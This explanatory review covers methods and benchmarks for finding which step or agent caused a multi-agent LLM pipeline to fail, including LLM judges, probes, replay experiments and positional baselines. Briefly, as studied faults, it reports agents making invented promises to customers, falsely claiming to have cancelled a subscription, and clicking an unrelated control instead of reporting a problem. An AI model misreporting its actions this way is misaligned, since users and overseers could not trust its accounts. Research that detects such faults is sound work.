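The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) ran several older methods on all 184 logs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and showed it the correct answers. With the original prompt for reading the whole log at once, the model found the right step in 40% of the short logs but 3% of the long ones (two of 58). A later prompt, A2P, also has the model read the log in one pass but guides it through causes and corrections. With A2P, the model found the right step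 in 50% of the short logs and 29% of the long ones.

Miscounting steps is one possible cause of the very low scores for a single reading, which were not due to a limit on how much a model can take in at once. The original prompt shows a conversation as an unnumbered list and explains how to work out a step's number from its position. Miscounting would also fit the earlier finding that GPT-4o often picked a step within five of the labeled one but rarely the labeled step itself.

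Judges still struggle with much longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, in areas such as code repair, travel planning and web tasks. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the decisive error. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of the logs.

The paper's own method, RCTA, reached 24.1%. It summarises the log in segments, picks suspicious steps from the summaries, and retrieves the original text of those steps. If the log contains the instruction an agent received, RCTA includes it and asks the judge whether the error was already in the instruction. On a subset of 200 logs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the faulty step 17% of the time from a single reading and 30% with RCTA. Kimi K3 reached 31.5% with RCTA, the highest score in that test.

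Agent scores on LongRCA Bench should also be compared with a baseline. Always naming the role that fails most often in each kind of task would be right 40.3% of the time, while RCTA is right 51.1% of the time.

### What small models compute but don't output

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether weak judges fail to detect the error or detect it and then name the wrong step. They tested this with linear probes on seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. They ran each log through a model, recorded the activations at the end of every step, and trained the probe to give high scores to the steps that annotators had marked as decisive. On a new log, the probe's prediction is the step with the highest score.

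The probes did far better than the models' own answers. Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 9 of the 63 short logs with any of three prompting methods. A probe on the same model found it in 30, and GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 33 by prompting. On the 28 long logs, the probe found the right step in 8, compared with 2 for the best prompting method.

This doesn't prove that the small models encode the answer internally but fail to output it. The probes were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, while the prompted models saw no examples, so a probe could have learned the annotators' habits or where these systems tend to fail. Zheng and colleagues also trained separate probes at two points in every layer of each model, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose which one to report. If they chose by test score, the reported figures are too high.

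A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier text it draws on, concentrated on the faulty step more reliably than others. Other heads strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. The researchers took the step that the first set of heads attended to most and steered the second set towards writing its number, a method they call grafting. Grafting had higher step accuracy than the best of the three prompts for all seven models, on both short and long logs.

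Qwen 7B's score rose from 9 to 19 out of 63 on short logs, but by only one log on the long ones. Choosing the heads still required labelled examples, but the answer now came from the model itself. The method works only on models whose internals are accessible, which excludes most commercial judges.

### Designs that do more than ask once

*RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) adds evaluators that check the judge's choice. The judge proposes a step and gives separate reasons for thinking that the action was a mistake, that it was the earliest critical one, and that correcting it would have saved the run. Three LLM evaluators each check one reason and return a confidence score from 0 to 100. A fixed rule provides a fourth score by checking that the proposed step matches the log. If the four scores total more than 350, the search stops. Otherwise the judge reads the criticism and tries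 again, up to a maximum number of rounds. If no proposal passes by then, *RAFFLES* returns the one with the highest total.

Suppose the judge first blamed the checker in the parental-leave run. The evaluator for mistakes might give 95, since the checker did approve a false statement. The evaluator for the earliest error might give 20, because the reader went wrong first. The third might give 15, because blocking the reply would still leave the employee without an answer. With 100 from the rule, the total is 230, and the judge has to reconsider. RAFFLES can also conclude that a run contains no decisive error, which JUDGEFLOW's forced ranking does not allow.

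RAFFLES, using Claude Sonnet 4 and without access to the correct answers, raised step accuracy on Who&When from a previous best of 38.1% to 51.6% on short logs, and from 18.2% to 27.6% on long ones. Judging a nine-step log cost about 12 cents. Its advantage was smaller when Luo and colleagues later rebuilt it from its description and ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It found the right step in 81 of the 184 logs, while the single-pass A2P prompt found it in 80 with a quarter of the tokens. RAFFLES was better on long logs and A2P on short ones.

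Adding evaluators doesn't guarantee a more accurate judgment. In *Who Broke the System?*, each evaluator names the step it considers faulty, and a vote weighted by confidence selects one of those steps. The paper reports that this vote located errors poorly when used as the final answer, and that the gains came from retraining the judge on the evaluators' feedback.

Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, examine what happens when one step uses the output of another. Their method uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It works in three stages:

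1. For every step, Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE keeps the links with a probability of at least 0.3.
2. BLADE takes up to two of the strongest sources for each step and audits the handoff. Jev chooses among nine labels, which cover faithful use, new errors such as misreading a source, and errors that the step inherited or repaired.
3. Jev reads the whole log again together with the audit findings and picks the decisive step. Any step remains eligible, whether or not the audit found fault with it.

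In the running example, the judge should label the handoff from the retriever to the reader a misreading. The handoff from the reader to the checker is harder to label because the checker passed on an existing error but also accepted a claim without verifying it, which BLADE counts as a new error. The last stage is meant to settle such cases.

BLADE works without being given the correct answer. On Who&When, it found the faulty step in 54.0% of the short logs and 31.0% of the long ones, compared with 50.0% and 24.1% when the same model read the whole log at once. Binary search with Jev also reached 31.0% on the long logs. Across five sets of logs, BLADE beat a single reading by an average of 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 8.6). Testing all 1,228 logs cost about $1.90.

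Three of those five sets contain errors that researchers inserted, and these can leave traces. In one set, a single field of the log revealed the error's location in 636 of 811 runs until Guo and colleagues removed the field. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies another system whose recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error.

The audits were also much more informative on inserted errors. In Magentic-One logs where researchers had inserted an error, a step in which BLADE found a new error was the decisive one 59.5% of the time. On Who&When, where failures arose naturally, such a step was decisive 11.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for steps without a finding. An audit finding is therefore a useful hint in natural failures, but most flagged steps are not decisive.

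CoLFA, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses fixed rules to select the steps that the judge reads in detail, so it needs only one model call. It first keeps every step of the agent that produced the final output. It then traces back to the agent that handed over material to that one, following instructions between agents and distinctive numbers, names or quotations that recur in the log. Finally, it adds the steps in which other agents supplied instructions or inputs. The judge receives the selected steps, with pointers in place of repeated text, and a brief outline of the whole run. The judge must choose the faulty step from those selected.

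CoLFA is meant for logs with dozens or hundreds of steps, and on a pipeline with three steps it would leave nothing out. On LongRCA Bench it found the exact step in 21.8% of logs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 23.6% with GLM-5.3-Flash. The best methods it was compared with scored 18.9% and 21.8%, and CoLFA used about 80% to 90% fewer tokens. Both leads are slightly larger than sampling error would explain. On Who&When, CoLFA led by two or three points with the same two models, which could be chance. It also came first with Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 46.2% against 44.0% for RAFFLES.

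One of the paper's control experiments separates the effect of selecting steps from the effect of the prompt's wording. On Who&When, DeepSeek found 17.4% of the faulty steps with the original single-reading prompt, 37.0% with CoLFA's prompt and the full text of every step, and 44.6% with the complete method. On LongRCA Bench, the figures were 1.4%, 17.9% and 21.8%. Most of the improvement over the 2025 method therefore came from better instructions.

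The selection also limits the judge's accuracy, because the judge cannot name a step that was left out. On the multi-agent logs of LongRCA Bench, the selection kept about half of the steps and included the faulty one in 79% of cases.

### What the log has to contain

A judge can only use what the system recorded. Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not the exact input it received. Suppose the retriever in the running example returned ten passages, and the pipeline cut the list to five to fit the reader's prompt, dropping the leave policy. A log of outputs would show that the retriever returned the policy and that the reader replied that it wasn't there. The reader would appear to be at fault, although it never received the policy.

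TraceElephant records these inputs. It consists of 220 failed runs from three systems, with the full context that each module received, its output, its tool calls, and a description of the system's design and settings. Chen and colleagues removed parts of this record and measured how well a judge did from a single reading:

| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% |
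| No description of the system | 55% | 21% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% |

Step accuracy drops more than agent accuracy. The results for outputs alone are close to those Zhang and colleagues got from GPT-4o on the short logs in Who&When. Chen and colleagues also reviewed all 184 Who&When logs and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably locate the failure from the outputs. Some of the judges' errors on Who&When may therefore come from gaps in the logs.

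On TraceElephant, which has fuller logs, a single reading found the right step 28% of the time and the step-by-step procedure 17%, the reverse of their order on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompts grew too long for the model to use well. An LLM agent that looked up log entries as it needed them found the right step 30% of the time, and 33% when it could also rerun the system from a suspected step.

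Even with a complete log, a judge has more trouble finding a mistake that comes early. In Magentic-One runs, the judge found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, but 8% of those that occurred in the first third. A bad plan at the start may cause no visible trouble until a search fails many steps later.

When the modules in a pipeline have fixed roles, a judge can also use the log to answer narrower questions than which module is to blame. Naveed and colleagues had two LLMs record facts about each stage, such as which pieces of the needed information appear in the retrieved passages. Fixed rules then turned these facts into labels. The retriever is at fault if none of its passages contains anything needed for the answer, and a module that rewrites the question is at fault if it adds or drops a condition. In the parental-leave run, the first rule clears the retriever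 without an overall judgement about blame. The LLMs were given the reference answer and logs with the relevant evidence already marked, which a company would have to prepare for its own documents.

People don't fully agree on the labels either. Before discussing their differences, TraceElephant's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The longer logs of LongRCA Bench were harder to label. When two people labelled the same log independently, they named the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of the pairs, the steps they named were more than 20 apart. Two experts later resolved the disagreements and dropped the logs that stayed ambiguous, so the final labels should be more reliable than the first ones. Even so, a judge that scores 24% on this benchmark is being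 measured against labels that one careful human reader might match less than half the time.

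## Errors in blame, and what pooling many runs can fix

Careful annotators often disagree, partly because a failed run doesn't always have one clear cause. The test for a decisive error works best when correcting one step would have saved the run and no other step could equally be called decisive. When a failure doesn't fit that pattern, a judge's plausible verdict can send the optimiser to the wrong module.

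### Failures without one clear cause

A later module can repeat an earlier error. Suppose the retriever returns last year's leave policy, the reader reports last year's figure, and the checker approves it because it matches the passage. The wrong figure first appears as an answer in the reader's output, so a judge might blame the reader for the retriever's error. According to *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), judges often confuse symptoms with causes in this way.

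Tracing the error back as far as possible can also give the wrong answer. *DeFA* (2026), which builds a graph of how errors spread, includes an example from Who&When. At step 12, a web-browsing agent finds a table of film rankings. At step 16, another agent relies on that table when comparing two rankings, and step 19 reports the count that follows from the comparison. The chain starts at step 12, but both the annotators and DeFA place the error at step 16. Guo and colleagues argue, for the same reason, that besides tracing dependencies, a judge must examine how each agent used what it received.

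A run can contain two faults that are each enough to ruin it. Suppose the retriever misses the leave policy, and the reader's prompt wrongly tells it to refer every question about leave to the HR department. Fixing only the retriever would not help, because the reader would still refer the employee to HR. If only the prompt were fixed, the reader would have no policy to read. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests a step by correcting it and letting the rest of the run unfold, and by that test neither fault is decisive. The Who&When formula attributes the failure to the retriever, because it corrects the later steps along with the one being tested. An optimiser that repaired only the retriever would not raise the score and would probably discard a correct edit.

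Sometimes modules fail only in combination. Suppose the retriever returns an old leave policy followed by the current one, and the reader always uses the first passage. The run would succeed if the retriever returned only the current policy or if the reader checked dates, so both errors are decisive, and the earliest-error rule selects the retriever's. DeFA instead compares how directly each error explains the failure and how strong the evidence is, so it might select the reader's.

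*Automatic Failure Attribution* divides blame among modules using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A module's Shapley value is the improvement from repairing it, averaged over every order in which the modules could be repaired. With the two leave policies, the first repair fixes the run, whichever module it is, so the retriever and the reader each get half the blame. With the missed policy and the faulty prompt, the run is fixed only after the second repair, and they again get half each. The shares are the same even though the first failure needs one edit and the second needs two.

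A run can also fail because the system stops too early. Suppose the pipeline can search up to three times. The first search finds a handbook page that refers readers to the leave policy for the figures, and the pipeline then stops and tells the employee to contact HR. Another search would have found the answer. The definition from Chen and colleagues doesn't identify a faulty step here, because failure wasn't inevitable until the run ended.

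### How often replay finds a decisive step

Early stopping can account for most of a system's failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents on τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to serve simulated airline or shop customers. The benchmark scores a run by the final state of a database, so the researchers could replay a failed run and check at each point whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state.

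Of 596 failures by Llama 3.1 8B, only 66 (11%) contained a step that put the goal out of reach. In the other 530, the agent stopped while success was still possible, for example by handing the customer to a human. Replay confirmed a decisive step in 36% of the airline failures and 2% of the shop failures.

When replay found no decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif labeled the point where the agent gave up, so that every failure had a label. That point is at or near the end of the run. On three other sets of Llama runs, always choosing the last step therefore matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than this on all three sets. On the longer runs of the 70B model, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases and matched the label in 6.

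Part of this gap was a disagreement about what counts as decisive. When the researchers told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the label for an early stop is the point of giving up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one airline set and from 5% to 31% on the other, still below the last-step rule. The rule did well only because of the labelling convention. On 38 failures whose decisive step replay had confirmed, the best position rule scored 44%, compared with 43% for random guessing.

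The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step varies greatly between systems. It was 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom support tasks and 8% for a coding agent. A developer should probably check this share before using a judge to find the faulty step. If most runs fail because they stop early, changing the stopping rule is likely to help more than repairing the module the judge names.

Other logs have too many candidates for blame. In TRAIL, a set of 143 agent logs in which people marked the errors, 81% of the logs contain more than one error, and the average is four.

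### Subtracting what position alone can score

Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction that needs only the labelled steps and the length of each run:

1. Score three rules that ignore the content of the log, by always naming the first, middle or last step. Also calculate the score of a random guess.
2. Split the runs into two halves at random. Find which of the three rules does best on one half, then measure its accuracy on the other. Repeat this with many random splits and take the average.
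3. Subtract that average from the judge's accuracy, and test whether the difference could be due to chance.
4. When comparing several judges or datasets, adjust the tests for the number of comparisons.

The result is the positional lift,

$$L = \text{accuracy of the judge} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}$$

If the lift is reliably above zero, the judge used something in the log beyond these positions. A judge with zero lift may still have read the log's content but done no better than the rule.

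On the short logs of Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. (Naagarajan and Streif put the accuracy of random guessing at 12%, lower than the 19% in the original paper.) The best result in the 2025 paper, about 25%, is 9.5 points above always naming the first step, with a 95% interval of −1 to 19 points. RAFFLES is 35.7 points above it, a difference that chance cannot explain. On the long logs, always naming the last step scores 12.1%, more than any of the three main procedures in the 2025 paper.

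The choice of rule also matters, because always naming the second step is right on 26% of the short logs, slightly more often than the best judge of 2025. The early scores are therefore weak evidence that judges could find a faulty step at all, but the scores of around 50% from 2026 are well above what any of these rules achieves.

### Planted errors and the clues they leave

Labelling natural failures is slow, so many researchers plant an error at a known step instead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* examines whether judges then find the error or only recognise signs of the planting. It proposes four tests:

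- **Input restriction:** Try to predict the label from only part of the log, such as the text of one step at a time.
- **Cue following:** Move or reword a suspected clue, leave the error where it is, and see whether the judge's answers change.
- **Residual accuracy:** Score the judge on the runs where a predictor that uses only the clue gets the wrong answer.
- **Aggregation:** Check whether the ranking of methods survives a different mix of failures or a different metric.

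In the first test, on Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with planted errors, a simple word-based classifier scored each step separately, without seeing the task or any other step. It picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, a system that plays a text game about household tasks, and in 95.2% of runs of another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1 read the whole log and found the faulty step in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs.

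Some of the planted errors are easy to spot in isolation. In one run, the agent argues that a CD is functionally the same kind of device as a cellphone, so it can put the CD in the desk instead. The classifier may have detected plainly stated mistakes like this one or traces left by planting them, and the tests don't show which. Either way, a judge can score high on these runs without comparing one step with another.

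ALFAgent's logs also contain the clue mentioned earlier, because the recorded reasoning stops at the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. The researchers fine-tuned two small models twice each on the labels and tested them on new tasks. They then had another LLM write plausible reasoning for the steps after the error. This moved the clue but left the error in place.

| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning added after the error |
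|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% / 99.7% | 64.0% / 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0% / 99.7% | 2.3% / 0.6% |

The fine-tuned judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points on the original logs but then lost 31 to 99 points, while the judges without fine-tuning lost at most 9. A company that trained a judge on errors planted in its own pipeline could get near-perfect test scores and then poor diagnoses of real failures.

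Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found the faulty turn in 82 of the 163 failures. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the planted failures and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. They tied only because about two-thirds of the failures were planted. The type of task may explain some of the difference between planted and natural failures, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from agentic tasks.

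The metric can also hide differences. On Aegis, where the task is to name every faulty agent in a conversation, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on a metric that gives partial credit, and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

When GPT-4.1 was wrong on the original ALFAgent logs, it usually chose a step after the real error (87 of 128 wrong answers). On τ-bench, GPT-4o tended to choose a step before the labelled one. A correction that shifted a judge's answers earlier or later would therefore not carry over from one system to another.

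### Faults that leave the answer unchanged

Some faults don't affect the final answer in a particular run. Suppose the pipeline should confirm that the employee has a permanent contract before quoting the leave policy. If it skips this check and the employee does have one, the reply is the same as in a correct run. If the next employee is a contractor, the same fault could lead to a wrong answer.

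*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested whether judges notice such faults. It used 100 correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk and 300 copies, each with one planted fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the copies, the reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It could not have detected any of them, because its input was the same with and without the fault. It was flagging the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination:

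$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of matching correct runs flagged}$$

For this judge, $\Delta$ was zero on all four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs, so $\Delta$ was 1. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, $\Delta$ was 0.69, so the instructions mattered as well as the extra information.

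The judge checked the steps, but it was still poor at checking the reply. In 50 runs, the planted fault was one of four sentences, each making an invented promise at the end. The judge caught one of these sentences in all eight runs that used it, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs combined. In one case it accepted a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the log.

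The judge was also worse at catching natural failures than planted ones. When the Qwen model ran the support desk itself, fixed rules found 13 failures in 60 runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Whether combining verdicts over many failed runs points to the right module depends on how the judge's errors are distributed.

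Suppose the retriever causes every failure in the running example. The judge correctly names it 40% of the time and names the reader and the checker 30% of the time each. Suppose a second judge also names the retriever 40% of the time, but names the reader 50% of the time and the checker 10%. If the verdicts are independent and a coin toss settles ties, these are the chances that the retriever receives the most blame:

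| Failed runs | Judge that divides its errors evenly | Judge that favours the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 37% |
| 100 | 81% | 14% |
| 400 | 98% | 2% |

The two judges are equally accurate on single runs, but more data makes the first almost certain to blame the right module and the second almost certain to blame the wrong one. After 400 failures, the reader receives the most blame from the second judge 98% of the time.

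The reason is that a module's lead grows faster than the random variation around it. If the judge names one module with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, then after $n$ failures

$$\text{expected lead} = n(p - q), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{n\left[p + q - (p - q)^2\right]}$$

For the first judge, the retriever's expected lead over the reader is 10 verdicts after 100 failures, with a standard deviation of 8.3. After 400 failures, the expected lead is 40 and the standard deviation is 16.6. For the second judge, $p - q$ is negative, so the retriever falls further behind as failures accumulate. Adding up ranks, as JUDGEFLOW does, also reduces noise without removing bias.

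Pipelines usually fail for more than one reason, and even a fairly accurate judge can misidentify the most common one. Suppose the retriever causes 60% of the failures and the reader 40%. The judge is always right about the reader's failures but blames the reader for half of the retriever's. It is then right about 70% of the failures, yet it blames the reader for 70% and the retriever for only 30%. A sample of failures with known causes would reveal this bias. If the judge recognises half of the retriever's failures in the sample and never blames the retriever wrongly, the retriever's true share must be about 30% ÷ 0.5 = 60%.

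The calculation in the table also assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but they often aren't. Ten failures caused by the same misleading passage may all lead the judge to the same mistaken verdict. Asking the judge to read one log several times has the same weakness. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three readings, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases the judge missed the promise in all three readings.

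Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, measured a strong bias of this kind. Six LLM agents in a simulated supply chain each completed a step and filed a report, in which they could name the step where they thought a fault had entered. Arslan planted faults equally often at the first five steps. When the fault was a missing document, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini named the first step in 95% of their attributions, wherever the document had gone missing. Pooling thousands of such reports would produce convincing but mostly false evidence against the first step.

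Another LLM, acting as an auditor, then read the reports and named the source of the fault. In about 60% of the GPT-4.1 mini runs, no agent had suggested the right step. The auditor found that step in 4.1% of those runs when it read the reports, and in 60.3% when it read the original documents instead. When Arslan removed the agents' suggestions but kept the rest of the reports, the auditor's accuracy on these runs rose to 45.2%.

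Where an agent had named the right step, removing the suggestions lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. A second simulation, about software delivery, showed no measurable loss. For the running example, this suggests hiding any note in which the checker blames the retriever, unless a test on labelled failures shows that such notes are usually right.

### Drawing one diagnosis from many logs

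A judge can also look for patterns across all the logs instead of giving a separate verdict on each. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of LLM agents that does this. Scout agents read a small sample of logs and propose explanations. Investigator agents then test each explanation on the full collection. They use an LLM to extract the relevant facts from every log, and code to count and compare those facts. An orchestrator decides what to investigate next and writes the report, which includes only confirmed findings, with their frequency and links to example logs.

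In the running example, a scout might notice that the retriever missed the right policy for three questions that used abbreviations. An investigator would then record for every log whether the question used an abbreviation and whether the retriever found the right policy, and compare the failure rates with and without abbreviations. One real finding, from an agent answering difficult academic questions, was that in 94 of 112 wrong answers that used Python, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

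Comparing failed runs with successful ones can remove some bias. If an LLM flags the reader module for misusing a passage in half of all failed runs and half of all successful ones, the difference is zero, and the finding gives no reason to edit the module. JUDGEFLOW can't make this comparison, because it gives its judge only failed runs. A difference between the groups still doesn't prove a cause, since difficult questions might lead to both the misuse and the failure. The comparison also wouldn't remove an extraction error that is more common in failed runs.

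The best evidence that these reports help comes from a study in which twelve professional software engineers each had 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six worked from an Insights Generator report and six from a report by Claude Code with subagents, and none knew which system had written their report. The original agent solved 27.0% of 100 held-out tasks. The improved versions averaged 57.4% with Insights Generator and 43.2% with the other report, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). But everyone in a group received the same report, so one unusually good or bad report could explain the gap. The study also had no group without a report, so it doesn't show how much of the 30-point gain with Insights Generator came from the diagnosis rather than the engineers' own skill.

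A second experiment included that control, with a coding agent in place of the engineers. On the spreadsheet tasks, the original agent scored between 41% and 44%. Averaged over two trials, the coding agent raised this to 78% without seeing any logs or reports, and to 84% with reports from Insights Generator, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a diagnosis. The difference between the two conditions came entirely from the second trial, since they tied at 80% in the first.

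The results were weaker on APEX-Agents, a set of long professional tasks. Engineers with Insights Generator reports reached 20.5%, those with the other report reached 18.4%, and the unmodified agent scored 19.4%. In the automated experiment, the best version with Insights Generator solved 42 of 144 tasks, compared with 35 without a report and about 31 for the unmodified agent. These figures come from single trials and from whichever round scored best on the test tasks, which exaggerates the gains. The reports used for the best version cost about $174 per round. With spending capped at $50 or less, Insights Generator solved 33 or 34 tasks, too few to distinguish it from the unmodified agent.

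## Testing a diagnosis by changing the step and rerunning

A diagnosis based only on a log is a hypothesis. The definition of a decisive error implies that a developer can test it by correcting the suspected step, rerunning the system and checking whether it succeeds. In the parental-leave run, a developer could return to the point where the reader received the passages, instruct it to quote the relevant sentence, and let the pipeline continue. Most of the judges described so far only predict the result of this test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier step should run it.

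### How DoVer tests a verdict

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated the experiment for teams of agents. DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", works through a failed run in five steps:

1. **Split the log.** Agents often abandon one plan and make another. An LLM marks each step that makes or revises a plan, which divides the log into separate attempts at the task.
2. **Propose a culprit.** For each attempt, an LLM names the agent at fault, the step and the reason.
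3. **Write an edit.** An LLM rewrites the orchestrator's plan, or its instruction to another agent. It can't change the agents' tools or code.
4. **Resume the run.** The system restores the state it saved at that step, applies the edit and continues from there. It does this three times.
5. **Classify the result.** The diagnosis is validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed, but in at least two the agents follow the edit and get roughly one milestone further, it is partially validated. If they follow the edit without making that progress, it is refuted. Anything else is inconclusive.

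An LLM condenses a human solution into at most five milestones. Another LLM decides whether the agents followed the edit, so the classification still depends partly on LLM judgment.

In one refuted diagnosis, for a question about train times, the LLM blamed the web-browsing agent for failing to find a data file that the agent had already opened. DoVer told the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the same agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time, so the failed rerun did not test the diagnosis.

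The first three rows below cover Magentic-One on web research and similar tasks, and the last covers a different team of agents on a set of maths problems. The agents used GPT-4o, which also wrote the edits.

| Source of the failures | Attempts edited | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench tasks | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
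| Who&When, GAIA tasks | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

These success rates are the share of reruns that succeeded, not the share of tasks. A GAIA task from Who&When had four attempts on average, so the share of tasks with at least one successful rerun could be higher, but the paper doesn't report it. Two simpler methods, which criticised the final answer and then revised it or gave the agents one more round, solved none of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When.

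The inconclusive cases also showed that the web-browsing agent couldn't scroll to the bottom of a page or read PDFs. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer solved three of these tasks.

### Why so many labels were uncertain

Ma, Zhang and colleagues also relabelled the 29 GAIA runs in Who&When and found the original label uncertain in 14 of them. They identified three reasons, some of which applied to the same run:

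- In nine runs, the agents tried several strategies, and each attempt could have its own decisive error.
- In five, two agents shared the fault. In one, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven, the researchers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-4o matched the label in 24% of the uncertain runs and 44% of the clearer ones, and GPT-5 in 7% and 53%. Part of this gap may be because the clearer runs had errors that were easier to locate. In five of those 15 runs, the labelled step is one where a content filter blocked a model call.

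The same researchers confirmed that judges had been miscounting steps. When GPT-4o read a whole log at once with the original prompt, it sometimes named a step number higher than the number of steps in the log. Numbering the steps raised its accuracy from 6% to 21% on the long logs of Who&When and from 15% to 40% on the short ones.

### Would the run have succeeded anyway?

LLM agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a rerun can succeed even if the edit did nothing. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied 536 failures in three agent frameworks. When they restarted the whole task, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. To hold the early steps fixed, they built a system that replays the recorded model and tool outputs up to a chosen step, then lets the agents act freely. With this system, the same failure recurred 81% of the time.

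The best method that restarted the whole task repaired 6.9% of the failures in up to three attempts. Making a single targeted edit at a suspicious step, with the earlier steps held fixed, repaired 20.1%, so the benefit of the edits did not come only from giving the agents another attempt.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure the effect of luck directly. Their benchmark uses 62 failures in a simulated back office for an online shop. An LLM reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action. The benchmark restores the state just before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, which serves as a placebo:

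$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes after the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes after the original action}}{5}$$

The placebo matters because returning to a random step and repeating the original action led to success 27.7% of the time. Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, succeeded in 55.8% of continuations. Subtracting the placebo success rate at the steps it chose left a causal repair of 51.3 points.

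In one run, the agent issued several refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models replaced the email. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email, so they scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund, one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, so it scored −60. Without the placebo, which reruns the original step, this edit would seem to have made no difference, although it lowered the success rate.

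DoVer has no such control. If every rerun had a 28% chance of success without any edit, at least two of three would succeed about 19% of the time, so DoVer would validate about one in five useless edits. That is slightly more than the 15% to 16% it validated on Who&When. The results from Luan and colleagues suggest that the true chance for those tasks could be much lower, but we can't tell without a placebo.

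### Freezing the later steps or regenerating them

After correcting a step, an experimenter must decide what to do with the steps after it. Pothuru and colleagues compare two options on questions that require a series of searches, called hops. They plant a fault at a known hop, let the agent continue, and keep the runs that end in a wrong answer. They then test one hop at a time, starting with the earliest, and blame the first whose repair restores the right answer.

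- **Frozen repair** repeats the search at one hop with clean documents, keeps the recorded results of all the other hops, and asks for a new final answer.
- **Regeneration** repairs the hop in the same way but discards everything after it, so the agent writes new queries and searches again.

The two tests disagreed on a question about the president of the country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birthplace. The agent found in the first hop that Husodo was born in Indonesia, in the second that the other country was East Timor, and in the third that its president was Francisco Guterres. The researchers then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second hop. The agent continued from there and replied that the documents didn't give the president's name.

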